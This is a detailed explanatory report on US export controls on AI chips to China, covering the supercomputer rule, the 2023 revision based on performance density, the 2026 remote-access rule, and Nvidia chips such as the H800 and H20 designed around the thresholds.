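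By May 2025 Tencent was rationing its chips, giving them first to businesses that earn money immediately, such as advertising, and second to training language models, according to KrASIA's *Tencent says chip stockpile can power AI training for "generations"*. It also put its own needs ahead of renting chips to customers. Lau added that Tencent could now get good results from smaller training clusters. GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* recounts that Moonshot had to stop accepting new Kimi subscribers in July 2026 for lack of computing power, just after its new model, Kimi K3, had taken first place on a public ranking of coding models.

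## Could the supercomputer rule have caught large clusters of permitted chips?

The supercomputer rule could have caught clusters of permitted chips, but only very large ones, and only if the seller knew what the buyer was building. Based on Nvidia's published speeds, a cluster in China counted as a supercomputer under the rule at about 5,100 A800s or 3,000 H800s, if the chips were close together. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s were probably below the limit.

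### What the rule covers

BIS placed the control in section 744.23 of the Export Administration Regulations, as part of the same October 2022 rule that created entry 3A090. It defined a supercomputer as a computing system that fits within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres) and has a theoretical maximum speed of at least:

- 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or
- 200 petaflops at 32 bits.

A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second on numbers that can have a fractional part. According to a note to the definition, the volume corresponds to 400 racks, each 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet.

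The control applies to many items that an exporter could otherwise send to China without a licence. These include chips in entry 3A991, where the A800 belonged, and servers containing such chips. The control does not cover goods with no entry on the control list, such as racks. A seller needs a licence if it knows that a covered item will help to design, build, install, run, maintain or repair a supercomputer in China, or will go into a component for one.

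The control covers repairs, so it also affects machines already running in 2022. Fire-Flyer, the older cluster built by DeepSeek's parent company, had about 10,000 A100s with a combined 64-bit speed of roughly 195 petaflops. If they fit within the rule's volume limit, a supplier would have needed a licence to send a replacement chip. BIS allowed no licence exceptions, not even the usual one for spare parts, and it reviewed applications with the same presumption of denial as for advanced chips.

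The foreign direct product rule for advanced chips did not cover the A800, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, because the chip is below the 3A090 thresholds. The separate foreign direct product rule for supercomputers has no such threshold, so it could cover an A800 shipped directly from Taiwan to a Chinese supercomputer.

Both the end-use control and its foreign counterpart depend on "knowledge", which in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness when a company deliberately ignores the facts. But a seller does not need a licence merely because a customer might later build something larger.

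### How many chips make a supercomputer?

Whether the rule could have caught a cluster depends on which of its chips' published speeds count. Nvidia's data-centre chips have both general-purpose cores and tensor cores. At 64 bits, the A100's general-purpose cores reach 9.7 trillion operations per second and its tensor cores reach 19.5 trillion. The table uses the higher figure because the tensor cores work at full 64-bit precision and the definition refers to the maximum.

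The choice is harder at 32 bits because tensor cores offer a format called TF32, which takes up 32 bits in memory but keeps only 19 of them when the chip multiplies. The table leaves out TF32 and uses the speed of the general-purpose cores, which handle all 32 bits.

| | A800 | H800 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 19.5 | about 1 | 67 |
| 32-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 19.5 | 67 | 67 |
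| Chips needed for 100 petaflops at 64 bits | 5,129 | about 100,000 | 1,493 |
| Chips needed for 200 petaflops at 32 bits | 10,257 | 2,986 | 2,986 |

A cluster needs to reach only one of the two limits to count as a supercomputer, so the smaller number in each column applies. An A800 cluster reaches the 64-bit limit first, while an H800 cluster reaches the 32-bit limit first.

DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had a combined speed of about 2 petaflops at 64 bits and 137 petaflops at 32 bits, or 69 percent of the 32-bit limit. If TF32 counted, the cluster would have had about 1,010 petaflops, five times the limit, and 405 H800s or 1,283 A800s would have been enough to count as a supercomputer. The definition does not mention TF32. Leaving it out is the more natural reading, since "single-precision (32-bit)" ordinarily means arithmetic that uses all 32 bits.

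### Did the H800's slower 64-bit arithmetic matter?

Nvidia cut the H800's 64-bit speed, which left the supercomputer rule's 32-bit limit as the only one likely to apply and so doubled the number of chips a buyer could put in one place. If the H800 had kept the H100's 64-bit speed, DeepSeek's cluster would have had 137 petaflops at 64 bits, over the limit of 100.

It is uncertain whether Nvidia intended this. Halving the 64-bit speed would have had the same effect on the chip count, yet Nvidia removed nearly all of it. Another possible reason is an older list entry for computers, 4A003, which uses a measure called adjusted peak performance. This measure counts only arithmetic at 64 bits or more, and an eight-chip H100 server has about three and a half times the 64-bit speed of an eight-chip A100 server. A limit on individual servers could therefore explain why Nvidia slowed 64-bit arithmetic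 on the H800 but not on the A800.

The supercomputer rule is one of several possible reasons for the size of DeepSeek's cluster. Engineers often build clusters in powers of two, and the next size up, 4,096 H800s, would have had 274 petaflops at 32 bits. StepFun trained a model on 4,096 H800s, a cluster that would have met the rule's definition of a supercomputer if the chips were close enough together. Even then, StepFun's suppliers would have broken the rule only if they supplied covered items without a licence, knowing their purpose.

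### Why an AI cluster could slip through

The definition does not count 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, the kinds developers mainly use to train language models. The largest H800 cluster below the limit, 2,985 chips, has nearly 3,000 petaflops at 16 bits and twice that at 8 bits. If each chip worked as fast as DeepSeek's did, this cluster could complete the main training of DeepSeek-V3 in about 37 days. Chips designed only for 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic would not count towards either limit, however many a buyer connected.

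The 64-bit and 32-bit limits make more sense for nuclear and missile simulations, which also worried BIS and depend on high-precision arithmetic. BIS had earlier put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List for using American processors in Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, supercomputers that BIS believed were used in nuclear weapons work.

Builders can also easily avoid the limit on volume by spacing out their servers. An H800 cluster of any size stays below 200 petaflops in every 41,600 cubic feet if each eight-chip server has about 112 cubic feet, slightly more than the 104 cubic feet BIS assumed for one rack. At that spacing, 16,384 H800s, the most DeepSeek's network design could connect, would need about 228,000 cubic feet. With racks 6.5 feet tall, they would occupy roughly 35,000 square feet of floor, including the aisles.

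Spreading the servers out requires longer cables, but 100 metres of optical fibre adds only about half a microsecond of delay, far less than the large transfers in training take. The extra floor space is a bigger drawback. Spreading out also carries some legal risk, because BIS did not specify the shape of the space. An official could draw a boundary that follows the racks closely and leaves out the gaps between them, which would bring more chips inside.

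It is less clear which machines make up one "system". A note to the definition describes a typical supercomputer as having thousands of "closely coupled" processor cores connected in parallel. A cluster that trains a single model fits this description well. The description is harder to apply to a data centre with just as many chips if a cloud company rents them out in small groups to unrelated customers but could later connect them for one large job.

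A seller may not know how large a cluster will become. Suppose three suppliers each sell 1,000 H800s to the same buyer. Each shipment provides 67 petaflops at 32 bits, for a total of 201. If none of the suppliers has reason to know about the others, none needs a licence under this rule. The third does need one if it knows that 2,000 chips are already in place and that its own will join them. The rule depends on knowledge at the time of each export or transfer, so the third sale does not make the first two unlawful.

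BIS estimated that section 744.23 would bring only five more licence applications a year, compared with 1,600 for the new requirements on advanced chips and the computers that contain them. Few companies would apply for a licence that BIS would probably refuse, but most of the 1,600 applications faced the same likely refusal. The low estimate suggests that BIS saw the control as a measure against a few exceptional machines rather than a second check on every large purchase of AI chips.

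BIS could also restrict the best-known Chinese supercomputer builders more simply, by naming them on the Entity List. In October 2022 it tightened the list's rules for 28 organisations, including seven national supercomputing centres. When a buyer is named, prosecutors do not have to prove how fast or how large a machine would be. In 2025 the American design-software company Cadence agreed to plead guilty over sales to the National University of Defense Technology. The case was based on the university's place on the Entity List and on sales made before the 2022 supercomputer definition existed.

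### Limits on total computing power

Section 744.23 applied to supercomputers in China, so a Chinese company could still rent one in another country. BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the American law firm Wiley. Under this interpretation, a data centre in Malaysia that rented chips to a customer in Beijing was not exporting them.

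In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to control where large clusters could be built. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) revised the chip controls and added a control on the weights, or learned parameters, of certain advanced closed models. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the framework was meant to let countries and companies that accepted security conditions obtain the large clusters needed to train advanced models.

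The framework exempted a group of close allies from its caps and kept the existing restrictions on China. For most other countries, it set limits in total processing performance (TPP):

- Each country could receive about 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027, equal to roughly 50,000 H100s.
- A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, outside the country's allocation.
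- Data-centre companies that BIS had approved could go well beyond the country limit, up to roughly 320,000 H100s in one country by the end of 2027.

These limits avoided several weaknesses of the 2022 definition. TPP covers 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, and a buyer could not have evaded the limits by spreading chips over a larger building. But BIS would have had to keep a running total for each country, and the limits would also have restricted many customers unconnected to China.

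Exporters never had to comply with them. Most of the changes were due to apply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the framework, amid protests from industry and American allies. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026.

### The 2026 rule on remote access

By then, renting chips abroad had become a large business. Megaspeed International used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the computing power to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. BIS had started to address remote use through conditions on individual licences. Its January 2026 policy for H200-class chips, published in the Federal Register (2026), required buyers in China and Macau to screen their customers and prevent unauthorised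 remote access.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) went much further by requiring a licence for data centres that provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The rule also covers these companies' foreign subsidiaries. BIS decides on applications case by case.

The threshold is much lower than the supercomputer limits:

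| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| A100 or A800 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 or H800 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 334 |

DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s have a combined TPP of about 32 million. If DeepSeek rented them from a data centre abroad, the cluster would be at 2.7 times the new threshold, even though it reached only 69 percent of the 32-bit supercomputer limit.

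In a current example, ByteDance gained access to more than 2,000 B200s in Norway through a deal between its Singapore subsidiary, Spring, and the British data-centre company Nscale (Morales, 2026, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips through Norway*). Those chips total at least 72 million TPP, six times the threshold. Using a Singapore subsidiary would not avoid the rule, because the test depends on where the ultimate parent company is headquartered. ByteDance might still qualify for an exemption if it used the chips only for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that selects videos for users of a social media app.

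Under the new rule, a data centre's owner or operator also needs a licence if the centre begins to provide computing power above the threshold after the chips have arrived. Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work among "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. The firm considers the threshold and the method of adding up sites key issues for companies to raise with BIS before comments close on 19 January 2027.

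Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which could limit their supply of new chips. BIS also made claims about the legality of earlier remote-access arrangements. Morrison Foerster call these claims contestable, and operators who relied on the opinions of 2009 and 2014 have a reason to contest them.

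A second part of the rule now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion to forbidden buyers. This requirement avoids some of the difficulty of proving knowledge, since an exporter always knows which country it is shipping to. The rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States, and their subsidiaries, if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. BIS also warned that it might impose import restrictions or further licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion.

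Enforcement will depend on BIS, a Commerce Department agency that may not have wanted the rule. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. According to TechSpot, former State Department official Chris McGuire called this unprecedented and told the Wall Street Journal that Commerce had resisted "to the bitter end". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce of blocking action on Megaspeed for months.

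A Chinese developer can also do substantial training below the threshold. At DeepSeek's speed per chip, 758 rented H100s could complete the main training of DeepSeek-V3 in about 146 days. To finish sooner, a developer could rent similar numbers of chips from several unconnected operators and use a method such as DiLoCo to train one model across them. It is unclear whether sites connected only by the customer would count as linked, and each operator might know only about its own share.

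Unlike the supercomputer control, the 2026 remote-access rule applies only to chips and computers that meet the thresholds on the control list. It does not require a licence for a data centre abroad to rent any number of chips to Chinese companies if all its chips fall below today's thresholds.

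## Why did the Commerce Department drop the interconnect test in October 2023?

BIS dropped the test because it had learned that some chips outside the 2022 control could train AI models almost as well as the chips it had restricted. On 17 October 2023 it released a new version of entry 3A090, based on a chip's computing score and its score per square millimetre of silicon. The speed of a chip's links no longer affects whether it is controlled. Under the new entry, both the A800 and the H800 needed a licence for export to China, which BIS would normally refuse.

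### The reasons BIS gave

In the revised rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) wrote that it had kept studying the 2022 controls, using published reports, public comments and intelligence, and had learned that certain other chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". BIS did not name these chips or publish any measurements, but the A800 and H800 fit the description.

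The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced the removal of "interconnect bandwidth" and attributed it to public comments, recent technology and BIS's own analysis. The comments probably mattered least. BIS received 43 comments and sorted them into 78 topics, only one of which concerned the transfer rate in 3A090. The commenter who raised it asked for a clearer method of calculating the rate, not for its removal.

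BIS also disclosed that it received fewer licence applications in the first year than the 1,700 it had predicted. Exporters had less reason to apply while they could sell the A800 without a licence.

BIS added performance density, the measure of computing per square millimetre, to stop buyers from getting round the computing threshold with a larger number of smaller data-centre chips that would be just as powerful together. This was a precaution against a future workaround, whereas the A800 and H800 were already on sale.

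### Explanations from outside

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says explicitly what BIS only implied, that BIS removed the parameter around which Nvidia had designed its chips for China. CSET thinks officials probably wanted to lower the computing threshold from 4,800 to 1,600 to cover weaker data-centre chips that a company could buy in large numbers. On its own, the lower threshold would also have covered discontinued data-centre chips and many gaming cards. CSET infers that BIS added performance density to spare the older chips, and a test of whether a chip is meant for data centres to spare the gaming cards.

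Neither BIS nor CSET explains why BIS removed the link threshold instead of lowering it. A lower threshold would have slowed training more. With a threshold of 300 GB/s, for example, an H800 would have had about 172 GB/s left for NVLink after PCIe. Under the assumptions used earlier for a dense model with 72 billion parameters, training would then have taken about 70 percent longer than on H100s if communication and computing did not overlap, but only about 7 percent longer if they overlapped perfectly. Developers could also have avoided splitting layers across chips, as DeepSeek did, and Nvidia had shown that it could start selling a chip with slower links within weeks.

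### How the new measures work

Total processing performance (TPP) is the 2022 computing score with a tighter definition:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The formula doubles the rate because manufacturers' datasheets count the multiplication and the addition as two operations. An A100 can perform 156 trillion of these steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992.

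The new definition also made clear that the A100's arithmetic counts as 16-bit, not 32-bit, because only the length of the two numbers being multiplied matters. The 2022 wording had left this unclear. BIS still required exporters to use the highest score at any bit length and to base it on the speed for dense models.

BIS also deleted the special formulas for artificial neurons, memristors and other unusual hardware. The new entry covers chips with at least one "digital" processing unit, so an entirely analogue chip appears to fall outside it.

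Performance density is

TPP ÷ applicable die area,

where a die is a single piece of silicon and its area is in square millimetres. BIS counts the whole area of every logic die with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat in it. According to CSET, factories typically use this design in manufacturing processes of 16 nanometres or below. In a briefing on 6 November 2023, BIS's Thea Kendler clarified that the area includes caches, the small memories built into a processor, but excludes separate stacks of memory in the same package.

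A designer therefore cannot lower a chip's density by adding memory stacks or a cheap die from an older factory. A chip made entirely with flat transistors has no applicable area, so its density is undefined, but such a chip is unlikely to reach a TPP of 1,600.

CSET also explains that exporters must add up the TPP and area of all the dies in a package, and of all the packages fixed to one circuit board. BIS was less precise when it told a commenter that entry 3A090 depends on "the performance of a single chip". The two accounts agree only if "chip" is read as broadly as US export rules define "integrated circuit", which can include several packages bonded to a common board.

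### Classifying a chip

The new entry has two levels. Data-centre chips in 3A090.a need an ordinary licence. Those in 3A090.b qualify for an exception that lets an exporter ship to China after notifying BIS, unless BIS objects within 25 days. An exporter can classify a chip in four steps:

1. Calculate the TPP. If it is below 1,600, the chip is outside 3A090.
2. If the TPP is 4,800 or more, the chip is in 3A090.a, whatever its density. A data-centre chip needs an ordinary licence, and any other chip can use the notification exception.
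3. If the TPP is between these limits and the manufacturer neither designed nor marketed the chip for data centres, the chip is outside 3A090.
4. If the TPP is between these limits and the chip is for data centres, calculate its density and use the table below.

| Performance density | TPP from 1,600 to below 2,400 | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.92 or more | 3A090.a: licence | 3A090.a: licence |
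| 3.2 to below 5.92 | 3A090.b: notification | 3A090.b: notification |
| 1.6 to below 3.2 | Not covered | 3A090.b: notification |
| Below 1.6 | Not covered | Not covered |

The next table applies these steps to Nvidia's published speeds and the sizes of its dies.

| Chip | TPP | Die area (square millimetres) | Density | For data centres? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 and A800 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Yes | Licence |
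| H100 and H800 | about 15,800 | 814 | about 19 | Yes | Licence |
| L40S | about 5,900 | 609 | 9.6 | Yes | Licence |
| L40 | about 2,900 | 609 | 4.8 | Yes | Notification |
| RTX 4090 | about 5,300 | 609 | 8.7 | No | Notification |
| RTX 4080 | about 3,100 | 379 | 8.2 | No | Not covered |
| V100 | 2,000 | 815 | 2.5 | Yes | Not covered |

The results match the list that Nvidia (2023) gave investors on the day of the announcement, which named the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40, L40S and RTX 4090. The last three have no NVLink, so the 2022 rule could not have covered them at any computing speed. By removing the link test, BIS restricted these three unaltered chips as well as the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had altered for China.

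The A800 exceeds the 4,800 limit by 4 percent and the density limit of 5.92 by 2 percent. BIS did not explain how it chose 5.92, but it may have used the A100 as its reference again.

If Nvidia sold the RTX 4080's silicon at the same speed for data centres, its performance density would put it in 3A090.a. CSET expects BIS and exporters' lawyers to judge whether a chip is for data centres from its publicity and datasheets, and from features such as a socket for high-bandwidth connections. A fast link can therefore still affect a chip's classification, as evidence that the chip was designed for data centres.

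### Smaller chips and idle silicon

If the rule had set only a threshold of 4,800 for each chip, a designer could have split the A100 in half and sold two unrestricted chips instead. A limit on performance density prevents this because halving the chip halves both its computing power and its area, so the ratio stays the same.

| A100 design divided into | TPP of each chip | Area of each chip (square millimetres) | Density | Result for a data-centre chip |
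|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Licence |
| 2 | 2,496 | 413 | 6.0 | Licence |
| 3 | 1,664 | 275 | 6.0 | Licence |
| 4 | 1,248 | 207 | 6.0 | Not covered |

The last row shows that splitting still works if the pieces are small enough. A designer has to split an A100 into four chips to get each below 1,600, and an H100 into ten. On CSET's reading, the designer also has to sell the pieces on separate boards, since their scores would otherwise be added together. The buyer then needs many more boards and network connections, and data that used to stay on one chip has to travel between chips. BIS no longer tested link speed, but slow communication still discourages buyers from building a cluster out of very small chips.

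Adding silicon has the opposite effect to splitting. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,300 needs a licence if its area is 380 square millimetres, because its density is 6.05. At 400 square millimetres, the density is 5.75 and the exporter only has to notify BIS. At 720 square millimetres, the density is 3.19 and the entry no longer covers the chip, although its computing speed is the same.

The extra area can be idle. BIS did not mention idle silicon, but its definition includes "all die area" of the relevant dies, with no exception for parts the manufacturer has switched off. The A100's density is already lower because some of its tensor cores are switched off. It would be about 7.2 if they were all active at the same clock speed.

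A designer can therefore lower performance density by disabling most of the computing units on a large existing chip, as Nvidia did for the H20, its next chip for China. Adding blank silicon to a new design would be more expensive, because each wafer would yield fewer chips. Chip factories also cannot print a single die much larger than the H100's. Neither method exempts a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, which BIS controls regardless of density. Nvidia would have had to cut the H800's computing speed by about 70 percent before its area mattered.

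### Where link speed remained

The revised rule is inconsistent about whether it keeps the transfer rate as a parameter. In Topic 21 of its replies to comments, BIS responded to a request for a clearer definition by writing that it "retains this parameter in the revised ECCN 3A090", an entry on the control list. The revised entry contains no such parameter, and the press release announced its removal. The reply may be left over from an earlier draft. Exporters have to follow the text of the entry, so the mistake had no legal effect on the A800 or H800.

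A link-speed test remained in entry 3A991.p, which covers less powerful chips. BIS kept the entry's limit of 150 GB/s and changed only the note on how to count operations. The entry still did not require a licence for ordinary Chinese customers.

BIS also clarified the supercomputer control after a commenter asked what "closely coupled" processor cores meant in the notes to the definition. BIS said the term meant cores in one place, joined by a high-speed connection such as InfiniBand or Ethernet. Computers linked over long distances through the internet do not count. BIS set no minimum speed for the connection.

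At the end of the same rule, BIS asked for technical ways to exempt powerful chips that could not work together in very large numbers. Its example was a product with up to 256 AI chips, which could exchange data freely among themselves but whose link speed to anything outside the product would be capped at 1 GB/s. Each device would prove its identity to the others with a cryptographic signature, using a secret key in tamper-proof hardware.

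This limit is far stricter than the one BIS had just removed. In DeepSeek's cluster, every H800 had its own 50 GB/s network card, so 256 H800s could together send 12,800 GB/s to the network. The proposal also applies the limit to a whole group of chips, whereas the 2022 rule applied it to each chip.

A group of 256 H800s, working at DeepSeek's speed per chip, could still complete the main training of DeepSeek-V3 in about 14 months. Researchers have since trained a 72-billion-parameter model over internet connections much slower than 1 GB/s, so the limit would not reliably stop several groups from working on one model. BIS had not added such an exemption to 3A090 by February 2025.

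In January 2026, BIS brought interconnect bandwidth back as a reporting requirement. An exporter who wants case-by-case review of a sale to China must state the chip's interconnect bandwidth for the testing laboratory to confirm, but BIS set no maximum. To qualify for this review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

### Industry's objections

BIS accepted many of the technical complaints about the 2022 entry. Commenters pointed out that the industry had no agreed meaning for "operations", and BIS responded with the multiply-accumulate formula. Others asked how to score programmable chips, which have no fixed computing or communication ability until a customer configures them. BIS considered publishing a practical guide, then decided with its technical advisory committee that a simpler entry would be better.

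BIS was less receptive to requests for a narrower control. One commenter wanted to exempt civilian computers that contained only one restricted chip. BIS refused because buyers could then obtain restricted chips by ordering them inside larger machines. Another objection was that China's weapons mostly use older chips. BIS replied that the most advanced weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, and the supercomputers that help design weapons depend on advanced chips.

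Several commenters warned that the controls would help Chinese and other foreign suppliers. BIS acknowledged the risk for Chinese suppliers and promised to watch it, but wrote that economic concerns could not deter it from protecting national security. Another commenter said the rules were so complex that only a small group of specialists could understand them. BIS disagreed, but it listed simplification as one aim of the revision.

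The dispute over timing is most relevant to the A800. Industry groups asked BIS to consult them before issuing rules and to allow more time before the rules took effect. BIS answered that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to buy key chipmaking equipment and stockpile supercomputer parts. Yet Chinese companies had nearly a year to buy A800s and seven months to buy H800s.

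### The year between the rules

BIS released the revised rule a little over 11 months after Nvidia confirmed that it was selling the A800. BIS did not explain why the revision took that long, but it had extended the public comment period and wrote that it had worked "extensively" with its advisory committees on the new parameters for 3A090. The revision also went well beyond the two Nvidia chips. According to CSET, it extended the chip controls to 43 more countries, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia.

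Nobody has published a count of the A800s and H800s that reached China in that time, but Nvidia's accounts provide a rough upper limit on spending. Its data-centre revenue from November 2022 to October 2023 was about $32.7 billion. If the 20 to 25 percent share that Nvidia reported for China and the other affected markets held for the whole year, customers there spent between $6.5 billion and $8.2 billion. Spending on the A800 and H800 in China was lower, because these figures also cover other products and countries.

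### The end of A800 and H800 sales

BIS set the revised rule to take effect on 17 November 2023, which gave Nvidia a month to ship chips that would soon need a licence. Chinese companies had about $5 billion of orders outstanding. Fortune (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Nvidia had already completed its Chinese orders for 2023 and was trying to deliver some of the 2024 orders before the deadline.

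On 23 October, six days after the announcement, the government cut this period short by telling Nvidia that the licence requirement applied immediately to its data-centre products with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) lists the affected chips as the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S. The list leaves out the L40, whose TPP is below 4,800, and the RTX 4090, which is a gaming card.

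Nvidia therefore had 25 fewer days than it had expected to ship A800s and H800s without a licence. It is not publicly known how many of the 2024 orders it delivered in the six days before the notice. Colette Kress, then its chief financial officer, wrote that the earlier date would not meaningfully affect near-term results because demand elsewhere was so strong, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips*. Nvidia could sell the chips it had reserved for China to other customers, but Chinese companies had no such alternative. Those that had bought early, such as Tencent, relied on their stocks.

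### The entry since 2023

BIS has added to entry 3A090 several times but has kept the October 2023 thresholds. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) reprinted the entry's full text in February 2025 with the thresholds unchanged, and BIS's summary of its November 2026 rule lists no change to them.

By February 2025 the entry also had a third paragraph, 3A090.c, for high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that sits beside the processor in AI chips. It covers memory that can transfer more than 2 GB/s for each square millimetre of its package. The entry therefore used bandwidth as a threshold again, but for memory sold separately rather than for the links between processors.

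The other main addition deals with a practical weakness of TPP and density. CSET notes that chip factories lack the technology to calculate either measure from the design file they receive, so they mostly have to rely on what the customer tells them. In 2023 BIS gave them a simpler warning sign. If a planned product has more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the factory has to investigate before shipping it to a restricted destination.

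The 2025 text goes further and requires factories and packaging companies to presume that any advanced processor they export belongs in 3A090.a. They can overcome the presumption with a statement of the chip's TPP and density from a designer that BIS has approved or authorised. They can also overcome it by showing that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, if the factory packages it outside China and other embargoed countries or an approved company packages it. In November 2026 BIS reduced these options for designers that it has neither approved nor authorised, according to Morrison Foerster.

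## What happened when chips were designed to the new thresholds?

On 9 November 2023, SemiAnalysis published the specifications of Nvidia's next three data-centre chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2. BIS had released the revised rule just over three weeks earlier, and it had not yet taken effect. Nvidia added a gaming card, the RTX 4090D, in late December. All four fell just below the new thresholds, as the A800 and H800 had fallen below the old one.

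| Chip | TPP | Die area (square millimetres) | Density | For data centres? | Why 3A090 did not cover it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Yes | TPP below 2,400 and density below 3.2 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.1 | Yes | TPP below 2,400 and density below 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 295 | 5.2 | Yes | TPP below 1,600 |
| RTX 4090D | about 4,700 | 609 | 7.7 | No | TPP below 4,800 and not for data centres |

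Each chip is within 4 percent of a limit, but not always the same one. The L2 is slow enough that the density limit does not apply. The L20 uses the same silicon as the L40, but Nvidia cut its computing speed by about a third to bring the density below 3.2. The RTX 4090D has 11 percent less computing speed than the RTX 4090, and it is exempt from the density test because it is a gaming card.

The H20 is the most important of the four. Nvidia made it from the H100's large die, which keeps its performance density low. If its TPP had been 1.3 percent higher, at 2,400, exporters would have had to notify BIS before shipping it to China.

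### What the H20 kept

| Peak figures | H800 | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed, dense (trillion operations per second) | 989 | 148 | 989 | 989 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 96 | 80 | 141 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 3,350 | 4,000 | 3,350 | 4,800 |
| NVLink (GB/s) | 400 | 900 | 900 | 900 |

Nvidia had slowed the H800's links but kept its computing speed. For the H20, it cut computing speed by 85 percent but could restore NVLink to 900 GB/s because BIS no longer used link speed as a criterion. It also gave the H20 more and faster memory than the H100, and no version of entry 3A090 had limited memory capacity or speed.

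The H20's full-speed links did little for training. In the earlier example of a dense 72-billion-parameter model, eight H20s would need about 686 microseconds per token if communication did not overlap with computation, and NVLink traffic would take only 20 of those. If the H20s had the H800's slower links, their total would rise by only 4 percent. Eight H800s would need 146 microseconds and eight A800s would need 362, so the H20 was much worse for training than either chip BIS had just restricted.

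### Why it suited running models

Running a model makes different demands on a chip. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each new token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. A chip serving only a few users spends most of its time reading memory rather than calculating.

At peak rates, an H20 reads a dense model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, in 17.5 milliseconds, which allows 57 tokens per second. An H100 takes 20.9 milliseconds, which allows 48. The H20's slow arithmetic hardly affects its speed here, because the calculations for one token would take it less than half a millisecond.

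The H20's advantage shrinks as a chip serves more people at once, because the chip can read the parameters once for the whole group but must do separate calculations for each user. In this example, the H100 becomes faster at about 45 simultaneous users and is 4.5 times as fast at 200. The H100 is also up to 6.7 times as fast at processing a long prompt, because a chip can work on all the prompt's tokens together. Long conversations help the H20, since a chip must also read a separate record of each user's earlier text.

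Memory size also matters. DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on it, each have 671 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, either model fits into the 768 gigabytes of an eight-chip H20 server but not into the 640 gigabytes of an eight-chip H100 or H800 server. The model is split across the chips, which must exchange data for every token, so full-speed NVLink is useful.

Demand for the H20 followed this pattern. In May 2024 Reuters reported that Nvidia was selling the H20 for less than a competing chip from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. In February 2025, a month after DeepSeek released R1, Reuters reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had sharply increased their H20 orders to run DeepSeek's models.

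The distinction between running and training a model was also becoming less clear. Developers train reasoning models partly by having them generate many answers to the same problem and rewarding the good ones, and the H20 is good at generating answers.

### A notice, a warning and a letter

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had three ways to deal with a chip close to a threshold without rewriting the list. The first was the Notified Advanced Computing exception, created in the October 2023 rule, which gave officials 25 days to block a planned sale. But all four of the new chips were outside the entry, so Nvidia did not have to give notice of any sale. Sellers can depend more on a slightly slower chip that needs no notice than on a faster one whose sale BIS may block.

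On 2 December 2023, more than three weeks after the H20's specifications became public, Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, spoke at a defence conference in California. She warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a "cut line" in a way that let China do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

She did not carry out the threat. Nine days after making it, she told Reuters that Nvidia could and should sell AI chips to China, because most would be for commercial use, but that the government wanted to withhold the most powerful ones, which could train China's leading models. The H20 was arguably among the chips she said Nvidia could sell. Nvidia sold it without a licence until April 2025, 16 months after the warning. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia would deliver more than a million H20s that year, worth about $12 billion.

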